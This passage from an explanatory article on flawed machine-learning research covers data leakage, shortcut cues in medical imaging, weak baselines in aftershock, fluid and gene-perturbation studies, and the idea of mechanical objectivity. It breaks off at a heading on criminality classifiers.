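Fifty-eight papers appeared to have split their data after cutting it into segments. Thirty-three had tuned settings on all the data, 31 had picked features or models by their test scores, and 27 had reduced the number of features using the whole dataset. Only 37 papers could have made this last mistake, because the other 64 did not reduce their features at all. Of those 37, only two clearly used the training data alone.

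Two of the researchers judged each paper independently, and the whole team discussed disagreements. They marked a procedure as invalid when the wording gave them reason to believe that the fault had occurred, and as undetermined when the description was too vague to tell. The undetermined procedures numbered 13 for tuning, eight for feature reduction and four for segmentation. Khan and colleagues do not say outright whether they counted these as faults, but their totals show that they did not. Forty-two papers had one fault, 33 had two, 11 had three and two had all four, which makes 149 faults, the same as the number marked invalid.

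The 87% could be too low for that reason, or too high because some researchers may have used a correct method but described it badly. Only eight papers linked to any code, so Khan and colleagues could seldom check. The figure covers only one dataset and should not be applied to all EEG research. Still, they found most of these faults just by reading the papers, so the journals' reviewers could have found them too.

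### Eight types of leakage

Leakage also occurs outside EEG research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reports of it from many fields and sorted them into eight types.

- There is no test set. The researchers score the model on the cases they trained it on. A 2001 review of research on family relations found this in all 15 papers it covered.
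- Preparation mixes training and test data. In oversampling, for example, a program adds copies of rare cases to even out the groups. If it does so before the split, copies of test cases end up in the training data. Faulty preparation of a whole dataset also contributed to the retraction of a well-known paper on cancer and microbes.
- The researchers choose features using all the data, as in the second watermelon experiment.
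- The dataset contains duplicates, so the same case can be on both sides of the split. The repeated records in the Kaggle stroke and diabetes files create this risk.
- A feature gives the answer away. One model predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The model trains on the future. If it learns from wars of the 2000s and then "predicts" those of the 1990s, it has information that no forecaster could have had.
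- Test cases are related to training cases. One team tried to predict gene mutations in new patients from images of tissue, but images of the same patients were in both sets.
- The test cases do not represent the population in the claim. One study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier writers did not count an unrepresentative test set as leakage. They include it because, like other leakage, it arises from a link between features and outcome that does not exist in the population, and it produces a score that is too high for the claim being made. The score is misleading even if the term "leakage" is reserved for information that passes between the training and test sets.

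Whether test data can be related to the training data depends on the claim being tested. If a headset will only ever be used by the person who trained it, researchers can properly test it on new recordings from that person. To claim that it will work for strangers, they have to test it on people whose recordings were not used in training.

One project can contain several leaks. In *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs*, Ubaida, Haider and colleagues (2026) audited an autism-detection system that combined brain scans with two screening questionnaires and had a reported accuracy of 0.999. They found five leaks in its code. The largest came from the questionnaires. Both questionnaire datasets labelled a person autistic if their answers to ten questions added up to more than a set total, and the model received those ten answers,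 so it could calculate the label. Removing the questionnaires lowered the score by 0.362. After the team closed the other leaks and switched to the best remaining model, the score was 0.632, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The 2023 survey drew on 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together had found leakage in 294 papers. Kapoor and Narayanan have since expanded their list on the project website to 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. They last updated it in May 2024, so it does not include the 88 DEAP papers. Almost a quarter of the 648 papers come from one review in law, which found pitfalls in 156 of 171 papers.

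Kapoor and Narayanan's survey shows that the same mistakes have occurred in fields with little else in common, and that each field has tended to discover them independently. The totals cannot show what share of machine-learning-based science suffers from leakage, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that had found errors, and some of those reviews examined only one paper. They call their count a lower bound, partly because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code.

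### Predicting civil wars

To find out whether the conclusions of faulty papers would survive a correction, Kapoor and Narayanan reanalysed research on civil war, where several political scientists had reported that complex models predicted wars far better than logistic regression. They searched 124 papers and found 12 that predicted civil war, used a test set and shared complete code and data. Four of the 12, all published in leading journals, contained leakage. They were also the only ones that claimed complex models were superior.

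The clearest case is a 2016 paper by Muchlinski and colleagues, which reported an AUC of 0.94 for a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. Kapoor and Narayanan discovered that the test set was missing over 95% of its values, which the paper did not mention, and that 70 of the 90 variables had no values at all.

Researchers often fill gaps in their data with estimates, a step called imputation. Muchlinski and colleagues imputed the training and test data together, using a program that also took into account whether a war had broken out. If a country's agricultural exports were missing for a peaceful year, the program filled in a number typical of peaceful years in the training data, and for a war year it filled in a number typical of war years. The random forest therefore predicted war using numbers that already depended on whether war had broken out.

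The leak helped the random forest more than it helped logistic regression. The imputed export figures for peaceful years clustered in a narrow range. The forest's decision trees can isolate that range with one cut below it and another above it. In logistic regression, the predicted probability can only rise or fall steadily as a value increases, so the model cannot isolate the cluster.

Kapoor and Narayanan tested the explanation with simulated data. They created 2,000 cases, half labelled war and half peace, with one variable whose average differed between the groups by one standard deviation. No classifier can exceed about 69% accuracy on such cases in the long run. They then deleted a growing share of the values, up to 95%, and filled them in by the same method. The model's accuracy rose as they deleted more values.

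Three of the papers reported AUCs, which the corrections changed as follows. The regression columns show the AUC of the best older model that each paper used for comparison.

| Paper | Complex model, reported | Regression, reported | Complex model, corrected | Regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
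| Wang (2019) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Wang, like Colaresi and Mahmood, reused the training data in which Muchlinski and colleagues had already filled in missing values, so both papers contained the same error. Wang's paper and another published the same year criticized the 2016 study. Muchlinski and colleagues revised their code in reply, but nobody had noticed the imputation error, so it remained in the new version.

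The fourth paper, by Kaufman and colleagues, had a different fault. Its features included other researchers' records of whether a civil war was starting or under way. It reported 99% accuracy, but without those features the best model reached 97.5%, the same as predicting that each country would repeat its outcome from the year before.

The corrected scores are not a good measure of how predictable civil wars are. The test set is missing 95% of its values, and Kapoor and Narayanan caution against judging any model on such data. They showed that these four papers provide no good evidence that complex models beat logistic regression, even though the regressions had not been designed for prediction. Only four of the 12 papers had leakage, but those four included every paper that made the striking claim, so anyone who judged the new methods by their most impressive results would have relied entirely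 on faulty ones.

Another reason for caution was that nine of the 12 papers gave no measure of uncertainty when they compared models. One of the nine, which had no leakage, tested its model on data with only 11 outbreaks of war and reported an AUC of 0.85. Kapoor and Narayanan calculated that the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.66 to 0.95.

### Which types matter most

Some leaks change a score completely and others hardly affect it. Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured these effects on 2,047 public datasets, most of them tables with one row per case and a few columns of features. For each type of leakage, Roth ran the same analysis with and without the leak and compared the AUCs.

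| Fault | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Putting all the data on a common scale before splitting | about 0 |
| Choosing features on all the data, few features per case | 0.001 |
| Choosing features on all the data, many features per case | 0.018 |
| Using the test score to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Ignoring the order of events in time | 0.023 |
| Reporting the best of ten models by test score | 0.040 |
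| Reporting the best of ten random starting points | 0.045 |
| Training on copies of test cases | up to 0.073 |

Scaling the data before the split made almost no difference, although textbooks warn against it most often. A scale depends only on averages over all the cases, which a few test cases barely change. Choosing a model by its test score matters far more, and raised the AUC on 92% of the datasets. Copies of test cases in the training data do the most damage with flexible models, which can memorise individual cases.

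Part of the 0.040 gain is real, because Roth compared the best of ten models with one chosen at random, and some models are better than others. Roth attributes roughly 90% of the gain to luck on datasets of about 2,000 cases, but only about 10% on datasets of 10,000. The figure for random starting points is uncertain. A second experiment in the same paper found a rise of 0.016 for random forests and none for logistic regression, which gives the same answer from any starting point.

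Small datasets suffered most. With 50 cases, oversampling before the split raised the AUC by 0.247. With 2,000 cases, it raised it by 0.069.

When researchers prepare data before splitting them, it matters most whether the preparation uses the labels. Unlike scaling, the imputation in the civil war papers did use them, which is why it ruined the findings. Roth's data contain a milder example. Replacing each category, such as a profession, with the share of positive cases in that category also uses the labels, and doing this on all the data raised the AUC by 0.021.

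Roth's ranking does not cover the main fault in the watermelon experiment. Public datasets seldom record which rows come from the same person or recording, so Roth could test the effect of related cases on only one dataset, of advertisement clicks, where the rise was 0.01. In EEG data, the same type of fault raised accuracy from 52% to nearly 100%.

Brain scans also differ from ordinary tables in that each scan yields thousands of features. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) used scans of several hundred young people to predict their age, reasoning test score and attention problems. They measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual values, where 0 is useless and 1 is perfect.

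| Predicted from brain scans | Features chosen on training data | Features chosen on all data |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Reasoning | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Attention problems | 0.01 | 0.48 |

The scans predicted age well, and leakage added little. The scans contained almost no usable information about attention problems, but leakage produced a correlation high enough that many researchers would publish it. Entering a fifth of the participants twice had a similar effect, raising the correlation by 0.04 for age and 0.28 for attention problems. Leakage therefore inflates scores most when the scans contain the least information about the trait being predicted. A reader who sees only the published scores could conclude that brain scans predict attention problems better than they predict reasoning ability.

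Not every leak in this study mattered. Having relatives on both sides of the split changed the correlation by at most 0.02, except among twins, where the change reached 0.04. When Rosenblatt and colleagues leaked test data by correcting for background variables across the whole dataset, correlations fell by up to 0.09. A leak is always an error, but readers cannot tell from its presence alone how wrong the result is, or in which direction.

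Inflated scores also enter the summaries that doctors use. A 2024 meta-analysis of studies that tried to predict whether treatment would help people with depression concluded that brain scans predicted this better than clinical information such as symptoms. van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, found apparent leakage in at least 20 (45%) of the brain scan studies and in five (38%) of the clinical ones. Typically, researchers had picked the features that differed between patients who improved and those who did not, then tested a model with those features on the same patients.

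The meta-analysis used the diagnostic odds ratio, which compares the odds of a positive prediction in patients who improved with the odds in those who did not. A ratio of 1 means the prediction is no better than chance. Without the suspect studies, the pooled ratio fell from about 12.6 to 7.5 for brain scans and from about 5.1 to 3.7 for clinical information. Brain scans still predicted improvement better, but the difference was now barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

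## Misleading cues and weak comparisons

A team can keep its training and test data completely separate and still publish a misleading score. The model may rely on a shortcut, a cue that correlates with the label in the dataset but is unrelated to what the team is studying. Or the team may have compared the model with a baseline that was too easy to beat.

Readers have little chance of noticing that a model relies on a shortcut or was compared with a weak method, because the score is real. Careful repetition can expose data leakage, because the model would do worse on new cases of the same kind. But a model that relies on a shortcut will get the same score on new cases from the same source, and a model that beat a weak method will beat it again. The error is in how readers interpret the score or in the choice of comparison.

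### A mark on the scan

Suppose a hospital has two scanners and sends its sickest patients to the newer one, which prints a small mark in the corner of each image. Half the patients have the disease, and a model that uses only the mark classifies 95% of the images correctly. A second hospital has the same scanners but assigns patients to them at random, so the model's accuracy there is 50%, no better than guessing.

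Properly splitting the first hospital's patients between training and test sets doesn't help, because the mark is correlated with the diagnosis in the test images too. Cross-validation, or more images from the same hospital, would also give 95%.

The model may fail in the second hospital even if the images contain a real sign of the disease. Suppose a shadow on the lung agrees with the diagnosis in 80% of the images at both hospitals, and its errors are unrelated to those of the mark. In the first hospital, the mark changes the odds of disease by a factor of 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, and the shadow by a factor of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. If an image has the shadow but no mark, the odds of disease are 4 to 19, so the best guess is that the patient is healthy. Whenever the two cues disagree, the best guess follows the mark. A model that makes the best use of both cues therefore makes the same decisions as one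 that relies only on the mark, and it also scores 95% in the first hospital and 50% in the second. A model that used only the shadow would score 80% in both, but researchers who pick the model with the best test score would reject it.

*SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on detecting shortcuts, lists several documented cases of this kind. Some models recognised a collapsed lung by the chest drain in the image. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so these models were finding patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. In another case, knowing which scanner had taken an image was enough to predict the hip fracture labels perfectly.

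### Beer, beans and knees

In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling showed how easily a network can find shortcuts. They trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American research project, to predict whether the patients avoided beer or refried beans, which an X-ray should not reveal. Dartmouth Health, the researchers' own institution, reported in *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* that the predictions were surprisingly accurate. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a 2026 article on the language of AI, calls the accuracy for beans moderate.

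The networks relied on cues such as differences between X-ray machines and marks left by particular clinics, which can correlate with diet. If the patients of one clinic drink less beer than those of another, a network that can identify the clinic will predict beer drinking better than chance. Hill and his colleagues tried to remove such cues, with little success, because the network then used others it had not used before. It could even learn the year in which an X-ray was taken.

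The absurd questions work as a control, like the watermelon in the EEG experiments. A knee X-ray is so unlikely to show whether someone likes beans that readers look for another explanation of the score. If the same network had predicted a disease with a plausible link to the knee, the same accuracy could have passed for a medical discovery. Hill concludes that "the burden of proof just goes way up" when researchers use models to discover new patterns. The experiment casts less doubt on models that flag fractures, because a radiologist can check the X-ray for the break, than on models that detect patterns no person can see.

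### Chest images and COVID-19

In 2020, many teams tried to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans. Images of COVID-19 patients were scarce, so researchers often took them from one source and images of people without the disease from another. The source then always matched the diagnosis, so a model could use any difference between the two collections to predict the diagnosis without relying on signs of disease.

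Age was one such difference. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 papers in detail and found that 16 had drawn their comparison group from a pneumonia dataset of children aged one to five. The COVID-19 patients were adults, so a model could score well by telling adults from children. Most of the papers did not mention the children's ages. Roberts and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Maguolo and a co-author removed the lungs from the images. A model could still tell which collection an image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and 0.9997, and "diagnosed" COVID-19 with an AUC of 0.68.

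In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built a typical detection model to see which cues such models use. Their 408 images of COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while their more than 112,000 images without it came from a single American hospital. The model did well on held-out images from the same collections but lost half its predictive performance on images from Spain.

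The team then looked for the cause. X-rays usually carry a letter marking the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the two collections. When the researchers pasted in the style more common among the COVID-19 images, the network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose. Swapping random patches of the same size had a much smaller effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the estimate, because patients were positioned differently in the two collections.

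DeGrave and colleagues ruled out two other explanations for the drop. Simpler models, including a logistic regression, lost as much performance, so the network's size did not explain it. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some images labelled positive may have shown normal-looking lungs, but the drop remained when the researchers counted only images in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19. Networks could also learn genuine signs of disease in the lungs, but the team estimated that these accounted for only a minority of the model's performance.

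Collecting both groups from similar places did not solve the problem. A network trained on the Spanish images, which all came from one region, also did well on held-out images and badly on the American collection. Some shortcuts may even work on outside data. A network can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray in either collection, so if more men than women have COVID-19 in both, it can use sex as a cue and still pass the test. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the machine and its settings, can also act as shortcuts, and a person looking for stray letters would not notice them.

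Researchers often check for shortcuts with a map that highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the prediction. The maps in DeGrave and colleagues' study highlighted the letters, but this check can fail. *Mask of Truth*, a 2025 study, hid different parts of medical images and found that networks could use irrelevant regions. The networks' scores on these images gave strong evidence of a shortcut for chest X-rays but no sign of one for glaucoma, an eye disease. A map can also highlight the correct part of the eye while the network uses the wrong feature of it.

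### What the reviews of COVID-19 models found

Roberts and colleagues found 2,212 papers and preprints from January to October 2020. Of the 319 that described a relevant model, the team excluded 258 from the detailed review because they left out too much about their methods. Among the remaining 61, papers reported accuracies of up to 99% for networks that read chest X-rays and a perfect AUC for some models that read CT scans. The team judged that none of the models was fit for clinical use. It found a high risk of bias in the patients, measurements, outcomes or analysis of 54 papers, and the risk in at least one of these areas was unclear in the other seven. Forty-seven papers had tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. One claimed an external test on a dataset that contained its training data.

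The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2021 covers 62 papers and reaches the same conclusion, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported. That conclusion is about the evidence for the models, some of which may have worked better than their papers showed. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that they excluded papers from leading journals for poor documentation and that revised versions might pass.

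Later reviews disagree about how useful such models are. *Artificial intelligence-driven prediction of COVID-19-related hospitalization and death*, a 2023 review that was not limited to imaging, concluded that every model either had a high risk of bias or raised serious doubts about whether it applied to the intended patients. However, its table rates one study more favourably. *Prognosis of COVID-19 Using Artificial Intelligence* (2025) concluded that models using chest images can help doctors manage patients. It reported sensitivity of 71% and specificity of 69% for predicting death, and 88% and 89% respectively for judging severity.

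For death, those figures give a likelihood ratio of 0.71 / 0.31, or about 2.3, so a positive prediction only slightly more than doubles the odds of death. For severity the ratio is 8, which would be useful if the scores reflected the disease. But shortcuts can inflate a pooled score, as leakage did in the depression research, so a favourable summary doesn't rule out serious flaws in the studies behind it.

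Some teams trained classifiers to detect COVID-19 from sound recordings of people. Such a classifier can be much better than guessing but still worse than a questionnaire about symptoms. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) compared these classifiers with simple checkers that ask about symptoms and found no evidence that the classifiers did better.

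### A deep network for aftershocks

The best-known dispute about a baseline concerns earthquakes. A large earthquake sets off smaller ones, and in 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues at Harvard and Google reported in *Nature* that a deep network could forecast where. They divided the ground around 199 large earthquakes into cells and had the network predict which cells would have at least one aftershock. Its input for each cell was 12 numbers describing how the earthquake had changed the stress in the rock. On earthquakes held back for testing, the network reached an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.58 for Coulomb stress, a standard calculation of whether an earthquake has pushed nearby faults closer to slipping. The journal's news article was headlined *Artificial intelligence nails predictions of earthquake aftershocks*.

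Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, reran the analysis on the same data with logistic regression. They first used one number per cell, the sum of the sizes of the stress changes. They then replaced it with two numbers, the cell's distance from the ruptured fault and the fault's average slip.

| Method | Numbers fitted to the data | AUC |
|---|---|---|
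| Coulomb stress | none | 0.58 |
| Deep network | 13,451 | 0.85 |
| Regression on one stress measure | 2 | 0.85 |
| Regression on distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

With the distance *r* and the slip *d* both in metres, the last model is short enough to write out:

P(aftershock) = 1 / (1 + e^−(10.18 − 2.32 log₁₀ *r* + 1.16 log₁₀ *d*))

For a slip of one metre, the model gives an aftershock probability of 71% at a distance of 10 kilometres and about 20% at 100 kilometres. The training data contained equal numbers of cells with and without aftershocks, so these probabilities are not real frequencies. Only 5.4% of the test cells that the model rated above 50% had an aftershock, the same percentage as for the deep network.

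Seismologists have long known that aftershocks become rarer with distance from the fault, and the formula expresses little more than that. In *Forecasting aftershocks* (2019), Mignan explains why the network's size did not help. Deep networks do well on images, where the arrangement of thousands of pixels matters. DeVries and colleagues treated each cell as a separate case with 12 numbers, so the network's input was an ordinary table that did not include the overall pattern.

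*Nature* published the criticism in October 2019 as *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*, with a reply by Brendan Meade, the 2018 paper's senior author. Meade answered that the close match between the network and a simpler model was "a core result of our paper", according to *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019), an article on the AI news site Synced. Mignan and Broccardo agree that the 2018 paper showed that a few simple stress measures explained most of the network's success, but they object that Meade, DeVries and others had already tested the same measures in 2017, without a deep network, and obtained about 0.85.

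The reply therefore addresses the accusation of concealment but not the problem with the baseline. Coulomb stress was a reasonable baseline if the question was whether that theory predicts aftershocks well. But to show that deep learning improves forecasts, the network had to beat the best measure the team already knew, and it only equalled that measure.

Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, had raised a separate objection before the comment appeared. In *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019), Shah reports that the network scored much higher on the test data than on the training data, which he took as a sign of leakage. Such a gap is unusual, but it could also arise if the test earthquakes were easier to forecast. Mignan and Broccardo's comparison holds under either explanation, because all their models used the same data.

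Shah also complained that the team had used six layers when a simpler model was as accurate. In January 2019 *Nature* declined to correct the paper, saying that the researchers were concerned mainly with insight into nature and "not with details of the algorithm design". DeVries and Meade likewise wrote that they were earthquake scientists and had achieved their goal of gaining some insight into aftershock patterns. This defence has some force, since a flawed forecasting tool can still suggest a useful idea. But the reason to trust the insight was the network's success at forecasting, and how much that success meant depended on the details the journal set aside.

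In *Neural Network Applications in Earthquake Prediction (1994-2019)* (2019), Mignan and Broccardo reviewed 77 papers and concluded that simpler models seem to predict earthquakes at least as well as neural networks do.

### Faster than what?

Research on fluids usually reports how fast a calculation runs. Engineers describe the flow of air or water with partial differential equations, which relate changes in space to changes in time. They can seldom solve these exactly, so a program called a solver divides space into a grid and calculates approximate values at each point. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Many teams have trained neural networks to produce similar answers in less time.

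*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) sets two rules for a fair comparison between a neural network and a numerical solver. The two must be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the solver must be efficient for the equation being solved.

To see why the first rule matters, suppose a solver takes 1,000 seconds on a fine grid, with an error of 0.01%, and one second on a coarse grid, with an error of 1%. A network also takes one second and has an error of 1%. The network is 1,000 times faster than the solver on the fine grid, but no faster than the solver on the coarse grid, which has the same error as the network.

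McGreivy and Hakim found 82 papers, published up to April 2023, that compared a network's speed with a standard solver's. Seventy-six claimed the network was faster. Of these, 60 (79%) broke at least one of the rules, two were doubtful and 14 were fair. McGreivy and Hakim made these judgements themselves, but they counted a rule as satisfied when they were unsure. The fair papers tended to report smaller gains. Three papers compared the network with a weak solver in the abstract and with a stronger one later in the text.

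They then repeated the comparisons from ten papers, mostly highly cited ones on simple problems, with a stronger solver. The solver beat the network in seven. These are five of the ten:

| Problem | Network's published result | Against a stronger solver |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of a liquid, first network | 1,000 times faster | 7 times faster |
| Flow of a liquid, second network | 80 times faster | slightly slower |
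| Substance carried along by a current | 24 times faster | 10 times slower |
| Simplified flow with shock waves | 22 to 75 times faster | 4 to 10 times slower |
| Poisson's equation, often used for pressure | 12 times faster | 35 to 500 times slower |

The first network did have an advantage, but it was less than a hundredth of the one reported. Most readers could not have worked this out from the papers. According to McGreivy and Hakim, even people who have spent years writing solvers find it hard to predict which will be fastest on a given equation. Even when the published running times are correct and the solver is a respected one, it may suit the problem badly.

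Unfavourable comparisons also tend to go unpublished. McGreivy and Hakim examined 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular type that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers at this task. Only seven mentioned the difference in speed or computation, five of them in the abstract. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat a standard solver, 61 said so in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence, but not proof, of selective reporting. The teams using the slower networks may have cared about something other than speed. Still, someone who read only the abstracts would see most of the favourable comparisons and few of the unfavourable ones.

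The survey covers only fluids and related equations and leaves out weather and climate models, so its 79% figure does not apply to machine learning in physics as a whole.

### Predicting what genes do

Biologists can turn a gene in a cell up or down and measure how the activity of all the other genes changes. There are far too many combinations of genes to test them all, so a model that predicted the results would save a lot of laboratory work. Several teams have built deep networks for this, including foundation models, which are trained on data from millions of cells and then adapted to particular tasks.

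*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) tested seven deep-learning models, five of them foundation models. The first dataset came from an experiment that increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other half.

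The main baseline added the two single-gene effects. Suppose a gene's activity, measured on a logarithmic scale, is normally 5.0, rises to 6.0 when gene A is boosted, and falls to 4.5 when gene B is boosted. The prediction for boosting both is 6.0 + 4.5 − 5.0 = 5.5. This baseline used no data on pairs, but every deep model made larger errors.

Adding the two genes' separate effects works well because genes seldom interact in a way that changes the result. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues looked at 124,000 combinations of a boosted gene pair and a measured gene, and detected an interaction in about 4%. Those are the cases biologists most want to predict, and the additive rule misses all of them because it assumes genes don't interact. A deep model that found them would be valuable even if its average error were higher. But none of the deep models predicted interactions better than a rule that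 always predicts the activity of an untreated cell.

The team also tested models on single genes whose effects were missing from the training data. No deep model consistently beat a simple linear model, or even a baseline that predicted the average result of the training experiments for every gene.

The developers of these models had reported better results because they compared them with different methods. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, the 2023 paper that introduced one of the seven models, compared its predictions for unseen single genes with those of an older deep model called CPA, a prediction of no change, and a method that traced effects through a network of genes. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues note that CPA was never designed to predict the effects of unseen genes. They add that the linear model used to test scGPT, another of the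 seven, seems to have been set up so that it predicted no change for any unseen gene.

A critic can also put a rival model at a disadvantage by running it badly. To guard against this, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked each model's developers to check the code used to run it. The CPA team sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues reported the original ones. They acknowledge that they used only four datasets, all from cancer cell lines, which some developers exclude from training.

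Wong, Hill and Moccia, working at the drug company Pfizer, also found that a simple baseline beat the best deep models (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, 2025). *Systema*, a 2025 study of ten datasets, found that averages did about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT. Developers have started to use the harder test. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations*, which introduced a new deep model in 2025, includes Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' linear model among its baselines.

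Defenders of foundation models reasonably reply that the result depends on how one measures error. If most genes barely respond, a prediction close to the average has a small total error even when it misses the few responses that matter. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, reports that foundation models do better on some measures in several newer benchmarks, and concludes that "the jury is still out". It recommends choosing the measure to suit the intended use.

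The approach that consistently did best in Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues' tests of unseen genes was also linear, but it had first learned from gene-switching experiments in another type of cell. Training on such experiments helped more than training on millions of undisturbed cells. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported in July 2026 that a method without a neural network equalled or beat the deep models on four datasets in the related task of predicting how a new group of cells will respond to a known treatment.

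## Why a classifier's score is read as objective evidence

Suppose a network separates photographs labelled "criminal" from photographs labelled "non-criminal" with 90% accuracy. To conclude that criminals have distinctive faces, one must assume that the difference lies in the faces and not in something else about the photographs, that the label picks out people who commit crimes, and that the same difference would appear among other people, photographed elsewhere. The accuracy score is not a test of any of these assumptions. Yet people often go straight from "the model separates these labels" to "the world is like this", partly because of an old idea about what makes evidence objective.

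### Machines, numbers and judgement

The historians of science Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison call this idea mechanical objectivity. Their book *Objectivity* (2007) traces it to the nineteenth century, when many scientists came to see their own judgement as a source of error and preferred procedures that recorded nature without interference. The book opens with the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who spent almost two decades drawing the splashes of falling drops as he glimpsed them in a flash of light. His drawings were symmetrical. When he photographed the splashes in 1894, he saw that they were irregular and realised that he had been treating the irregular ones as accidents. The ideal has some merit, since the camera corrected a real bias, but Worthington still chose the drops, the lighting and the moment.

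The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials and experts often turn to strict rules of calculation when outsiders distrust their judgement. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, developed elaborate methods for weighing the costs and benefits of dams while railways, power companies and rival agencies were attacking its projects. Numbers are also easy to use far from where they were produced, because people can compare them with other numbers without knowing anything about who produced them.

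People trust a classifier's score both because it is a number and because an automatic procedure produced it. In their paper on recognising criminals by their faces, reprinted with a reply to its critics in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) wrote that a computer, unlike a human judge, has "no mental fatigue, no preconditioning of a bad sleep or meal". That is true, but it doesn't affect whether the photographs they gave the computer were comparable.

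### The theory-free ideal

In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) describes a related belief, the theory-free ideal. This is the belief that science should keep theory out of research as far as possible and that machine learning makes this achievable. "Theory" here means any prior knowledge or assumption about the thing being studied. Andrews quotes a Royal Society and Alan Turing Institute report that describes the standard method as looking for patterns in a large dataset "without taking into account anything about where the data came from". The researchers who built medical models on the Kaggle stroke file worked much the same way. Andrews accepts that most scientists would reject the ideal if someone stated it outright, but thinks it still influences their work, partly because funders reward claims of novelty.

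Andrews's main argument starts from induction, which means drawing general conclusions from particular cases. The philosopher David Hume pointed out that no number of past sunrises proves the sun will rise tomorrow. Something besides the observations has to justify the step to new cases. A classifier takes the same step when it labels a case that wasn't in its training data, so its label also needs a justification beyond that data.

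Mathematical results called the no-free-lunch theorems support a similar point. Suppose a model has to label two new photographs as criminal or non-criminal. There are four possible sets of correct answers. Whatever the model predicts, it gets both labels right in one of the four, one right in two of them, and neither right in the last. If all four are equally likely, every method averages 50% accuracy, however much data it was trained on. A method can do better than guessing only if some answers are more likely than others, for instance because similar faces tend to have similar labels, and that is an assumption about the world. Andrews notes that philosophers disagree about what the theorems imply, but the theorems do rule out a method that works on every problem without assumptions.

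Researchers make theoretical assumptions when they formulate the problem, gather the data, design and train the model, and decide what counts as success. To build a criminality classifier, they have to decide that there are two kinds of people, criminal and non-criminal, and that a court or the police can tell them apart. They also decide whose photographs to use, how closely to crop them, and whether 90% accuracy on held-out photographs is good enough. If they don't state these decisions, readers are unlikely to question them.

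Andrews contrasts AlphaFold, whose developers used theory openly, with the maps biologists use to group cells. AlphaFold's developers gave the model information about how related proteins had evolved, designed it around molecular geometry, and penalised predictions that broke known rules of chemical bonding. To make the maps, biologists compress measurements of thousands of genes per cell into two dimensions, then read the clusters as meaningful groups. Supporters recommend this method because it needs little human input. When Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tried it in 2021 on a shape they already knew, the map hid the shape's real structure and added groupings that did not exist.

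Several philosophers think that machine learning differs in kind from older methods. Srećković, Berber and Filipović argue that traditional statistical models represent an assumed cause, while machine-learning models make no assumptions about the mechanism. Boge argues that a computer simulation starts from a concept of the thing being studied, while deep learning starts only from a concept of the data, so it has too few concepts to explain anything. Boon agrees that machine learning is different and concludes that it cannot replace science.

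Andrews replies that the three accounts describe either a caricature or a case where the method has failed. The dispute is partly about the word "theory". The three accounts mostly use it to mean a theory of the mechanism, which a typical face classifier lacks because nothing in it refers to hormones, poverty or the courts. Andrews uses it to mean any assumption that went into the study, and every study has some. The face studies have a problem under either definition, because the accuracy of a model that contains no account of a mechanism cannot by itself show which mechanism produced the pattern.

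### Criminals and company websites

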